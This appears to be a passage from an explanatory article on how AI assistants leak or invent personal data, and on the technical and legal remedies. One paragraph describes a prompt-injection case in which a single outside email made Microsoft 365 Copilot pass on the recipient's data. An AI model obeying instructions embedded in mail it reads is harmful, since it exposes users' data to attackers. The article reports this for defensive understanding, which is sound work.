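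Futurism and EPIC suspect that Grok took the addresses from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. The lists of people with similar names fit this explanation. So do the former addresses, though they could equally have come from old training text. Grok's success rate is better evidence of where the addresses came from. In the Enron study, even with 63 runs, the models produced only about one in 600 of the email addresses that had appeared once in their training text. Grok gave current home addresses for almost a third of the people, usually at the first request. A live search is a much more likely source, unless those addresses were repeated across many broker sites in Grok's training text.

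## How personal data leaks in use, and what limits it

Grok could return home addresses because they were already online. Much of what people type into an assistant is not, such as symptoms, salaries or a draft letter to a divorce lawyer. This information can reach strangers even if the model memorises none of it, because companies store the conversations and increasingly connect their assistants to mail and files.

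### How conversations and files get out

The best-known early case was an ordinary software fault in which the language model played no part. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). OpenAI traced the bug to an open-source program that its servers used to fetch stored data, and said the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, puts the number of affected Italian users at about 440. Any website can send one customer's records to another by mistake, though few hold records as candid as conversations with a chatbot.

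Users can also publish a conversation without meaning to. An assistant's share button creates a web page that anyone with the link can open, and if the company lets search engines list the page, people can find it without the link. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. The users had ticked a box that made them discoverable, and OpenAI soon removed the option. The following month Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, whose share button gave no warning that search engines could list them.

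An assistant that reads someone's mail creates a different risk, because strangers write some of that mail. The user's request and the text of a fetched email enter the model as one input, and the model may follow an instruction in the email as if the user had given it. In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed that a single email from an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, pass on information from the recipient's messages and files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers, but an attack could have exposed a lot of data because Copilot could read whatever the employee could.

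When an AI agent reads a user's mailbox, the people who wrote the other messages never agreed to it and probably don't know about it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised this concern in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents extracted from private messages, but dropped the plans after the commission objected. The commission described a risk and did not report an actual leak.

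Ordinary chats can also become training text. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Checklist for the use of LLM-based chatbots* (2023) warned organisations that providers use inputs to train their models further. Models rarely reproduce details that appear only once in their training text, so the next model is unlikely to reproduce a detail from a single chat. But staff or contractors may read the chat while preparing the training text.

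Courts can also make a company keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The requirement ended for new conversations that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

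### Cleaning the training text

Defences against memorisation start before training. Removing repeated passages from the training data would probably prevent many leaks, because models are far more likely to reproduce details they saw dozens of times. But it would miss an email signature that appears under thousands of different messages, because the passages around it differ.

Developers can also search the text for personal data and delete it. Software can easily find phone numbers and email addresses by their format, but a simple filter removes a train company's helpline along with James Gray's number. It also misses indirect clues, such as those that placed one invented commenter in Qatar.

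The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national privacy regulators work together, encourages such cleaning in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. The draft lists measures such as excluding certain sources, deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible, and limiting memorisation. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the draft with openly acknowledging that a company may not know what it has collected and that a trained model can't easily unlearn it.

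### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one passage can influence the finished model. For any outcome, such as the model's writing a particular phone number,

$$P(\text{outcome, trained with the passage}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome, trained without it}) + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Developers achieve this protection by limiting how much each passage can change the model at every training step, then adding random noise.

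Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has an $\varepsilon$ of 2 for passages of 1,024 tokens. If a model trained without a passage would write the phone number in it once in a million tries, a model trained with the passage would write it at most about seven times in a million, because $e^2$ is about 7.4. But if the number appears in ten passages, the multiplier becomes $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too large for the guarantee to protect the number. Differential privacy therefore works best after developers have removed repeated text from the training data.

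This protection greatly lowers the model's quality. Google likened VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On a set of trivia questions, it scored about 11%, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored about 40%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a method that stops a model from learning a phone number it saw once also stops it from learning other facts it saw once. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that a model without those facts will produce more false statements unless it learns to abstain.

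A less resource-intensive approach is to train on artificial copies of private text. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) masks the obvious identifiers in each private text and has a model write several abstracts of it. Each abstract is scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original, random noise is added to the scores, and the highest-scoring is kept. Another model then writes variations, and filters remove any that are too close to the original. Tests to identify which private texts were used did about as well as random guessing.

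The formal guarantee covers only the choice among the abstracts, each of which comes from the private text and may contain a revealing detail. For 9,000 private posts and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the paper's formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 2.4, more than twice the whole range of the scores, so the choice is close to random. Most of the practical protection must therefore come from the rewriting and the filters, which have no formal guarantee.

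### Refusals, filters and edits

Once a model is in use, the simplest defence is to have it refuse certain requests, as most of the chatbots in Novak's test did. But refusing does not remove the information, and a differently worded request may still get it.

A filter on a person's name is harder to get around, but it blocks too much. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), from the Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb, describes a case in which OpenAI said it could block answers about a man only by blocking everything about him. Such a filter can also block answers about other people with the same name, such as the second Matt Novak whose number ChatGPT gave out.

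Editing tries to remove the detail itself. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, first prompted GPT-J-6B and two smaller models to find details they had memorised. For each detail they chose a harmless replacement, such as mail@domain.com, and estimated how much each layer contributed to producing the real one. They then changed the weights of every layer accordingly. The change to one layer is

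$$\Delta = (V^* - V_0^*)\,K^{*\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top} + K^*K^{*\top}\right)^{-1}$$

$K^*$ holds the layer's inputs for the memorised prompts, $V_0^*$ holds its current outputs for them, and $V^*$ holds the outputs that would lead to the replacement. $K_0$ holds the layer's inputs for ordinary text, taken from a sample of Wikipedia. Suppose each were a single number, with $K^*$ equal to 1 and a desired change in output of 1. If the layer never received that input on ordinary text, $K_0K_0^\top$ would be 0 and the edit would make the full change. If $K_0K_0^\top$ were 9, the edit would make only a tenth of the change, which protects the model's other knowledge but may leave the personal detail in place.

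In some configurations, the team could no longer extract any of the details. The method needs the training text, so normally only the model's developer can use it. It also edits only the details the developer has found.

Another approach changes the model's activations as it writes, without changing its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations using many thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers look for a feature that seems to represent a type of personal data, such as phone numbers, and shift the activations away from it. They usually count this as a success if the model then gives the real number a lower probability.

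Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested whether the chosen feature matters or any change of the same size would have the same effect. They trained three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented patient notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They then tried to suppress each kind of detail at three depths in each model. By the usual measure, 17 of the 36 attempts looked successful. Only one passed when the team also required that the real detail fall in the model's ranking of possible tokens and that the chosen feature have at least five times the effect of a random change on both measures.

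The ranking matters because a token can become less probable and still be the most probable one. The team's cut-off for apparent success was a fall of 0.3 in the average logarithm of the probability, which multiplies a typical token's probability by 0.74. A digit at 99% would drop to about 73%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would then produce a complete eleven-digit number about 3% of the time instead of 90%, but software that always picks the most probable token would still print it every time.

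In the case that passed, which involved names in a Llama model, accuracy on medical and general-knowledge tests changed by at most one point. In two of the failed cases, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points. So the method can work, at least on small models and invented records, but a developer who looks only at the fall in probability can't tell a working edit from general damage to the model.

### Limits on access and storage

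None of these defences would have stopped the ChatGPT fault or the indexed conversations, because neither leak depended on a model memorising the data. Limits on what an assistant can open or send address those leaks more directly. An assistant that can open only one folder can't disclose what is in the others, and one that must ask before sending anything gives its user a chance to stop a leak. But the user may approve without reading, and an assistant with no access to mail is little help in answering it.

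Keeping chats for less time reduces how much any one failure can expose. Someone who starts one chat a day has about 30 on file with a company that keeps them for a month, and about 1,100 with a company that keeps them for three years. But deleting chats doesn't remove copies that others have already made, and the New York order shows that a court can suspend deletion.

### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

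The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Regulators agree that it applies to training text containing personal details and to a model's answers about people, but they disagree about whether it applies to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model's weights contain no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only how such fragments tend to follow one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data, but those identify a particular person or something that belongs to one, while a fragment like "ller" does not. Extracting memorised text also takes skill,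 time and access to the training text for comparison. The commissioner says this may be more effort than the law takes into account, and that the extraction may even be illegal.

Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and people can sometimes obtain it on purpose or by accident. The EDPB therefore wants regulators to judge each model separately, and to treat it as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting a person's data, directly or through queries, is insignificant for everyone whose data went into training.

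| Question | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain personal data? | No | It depends on the model |
| Can privacy rights apply to the weights? | No, only to inputs and outputs | Yes, if the model isn't anonymous |
| Can unlawful training make later use unlawful? | No | Possibly, unless the model is anonymous |

Hamburg's argument from fragments would also imply that a text file contains no names. A text file stores "Mia Müller" as separate codes, one for each letter, and no single code refers to her, yet the file contains her name. The commissioner replies to a similar comparison, with encryption, that no key can restore the whole training text from a model. That is true, but it doesn't protect a woman whose phone number the model reproduces intact.

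The argument from effort is stronger against deliberate extraction than against accidental leaks. A researcher needs the training text to prove that a phone number was memorised, but a stranger can dial it without that text. Still, Hamburg is right that a plausible number in an answer is weak evidence that the model stored it, since most of the apparent email addresses in the Enron study were not on the list of real ones.

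The EDPB's position fits the evidence on memorisation better, but its test is very hard to pass. A low average leak rate isn't enough, because the model may still leak the details of a few people whose data appeared hundreds of times in training. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position in between. It argues that a model contains only the few details it memorised because they appeared often, and that it takes the right prompt to retrieve them. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. Even within Germany, the authorities differ. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

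Whether a model counts as anonymous may depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has the means to identify people. For example, a hospital that keeps the original notes could recognise a patient in a model's output where an outside laboratory could not.

### When a model invents facts about a person

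The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have false data corrected or erased. These rights depend on there being a record to correct. When a model guesses a birthday, there may be none, only probabilities that produce a different wrong date the next time it is asked.

noyb described roughly this situation in its first complaint against OpenAI, filed in Austria in April 2024 for an unnamed public figure. ChatGPT repeatedly got his date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so, and did not tell him what data it held about him or where the data came from.

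The second complaint concerns a far more damaging invention. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* notes that the answer also contained some true facts, including his home town, which would make the rest more believable to anyone who knew him. In its complaint, noyb (2025) accuses OpenAI of breaching the accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR.

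OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, and that online search had since made the service more accurate. According to Dawn (2025), Noyb accepted that ChatGPT no longer called Holmen a murderer, but maintained that the false information was still in the system. Outsiders can't verify Noyb's claim. The story may have been a one-off invention, in which case there may never have been anything to remove. But if the model's weights make it likely to generate the story, ChatGPT could repeat it whenever a search fails or finds nothing.

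Holmen can object to the answer on either view of the weights, because Hamburg accepts that people can demand correction or erasure of a system's outputs, and the EDPB counts inaccurate inferences as personal data. It remains unsettled how much a company must do to stop the answer from recurring. One possible standard is a failure rate. If OpenAI asked the model about Holmen 3,000 times, in varied wordings and with search turned off, and the accusation never appeared, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would be about 0.1%.

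Regulators have left companies little room to argue that correction is impossible. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping extend the duty of accuracy to personal data in a model's answers, according to REVERA's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*. But no regulator has yet applied these principles to Holmen's case. The Irish Data Protection Commission is leading it, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after the filing.

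### The Italian fine

The one large European fine against OpenAI no longer stands. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, announced the €15 million penalty in December 2024. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the regulator fined OpenAI partly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open with users about it. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that the investigation began with the fault of March 2023. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had not reported the fault to it and did not check users' ages.

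On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI without considering whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the court held that a case must move to the new lead regulator unless a final decision already exists.

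The accusations remain open, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The title of the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the record so far as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", meaning that the only fine issued no longer stands. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

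### Before typing, and after a leak

The surest protection is to leave out whatever the answer doesn't need. Someone who wants help with a difficult email can call the colleague "A" and drop the name of the firm. Removing names may not be enough, since an unusual job, a town and an age can together identify a person. Opting out of training, where the company allows it, and deleting old chats also help, though neither protects a chat from a technical fault or a court order. Copying out the useful paragraph is safer than creating a share link. A user who connects an assistant to mail or files can limit it to the folder the task requires and require approval before it sends anything.

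A person whose details turn up in answers should first save the exact question and answer, the date, the product name, and any links. If a linked page contains the detail, getting the page's owner to remove it helps with every assistant that searches the web, while a complaint to one AI company affects only that company's product. In the EU, the person can also ask the AI company what data it holds, demand correction or erasure, and complain to the national regulator if the company refuses. Holmen's case suggests that this can take years. A court may act faster against a damaging false statement, as the Munich court did for two publishers.

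Someone whose phone number has leaked may find it quicker to change it, but calls to the old number will then go to whoever is given it next.
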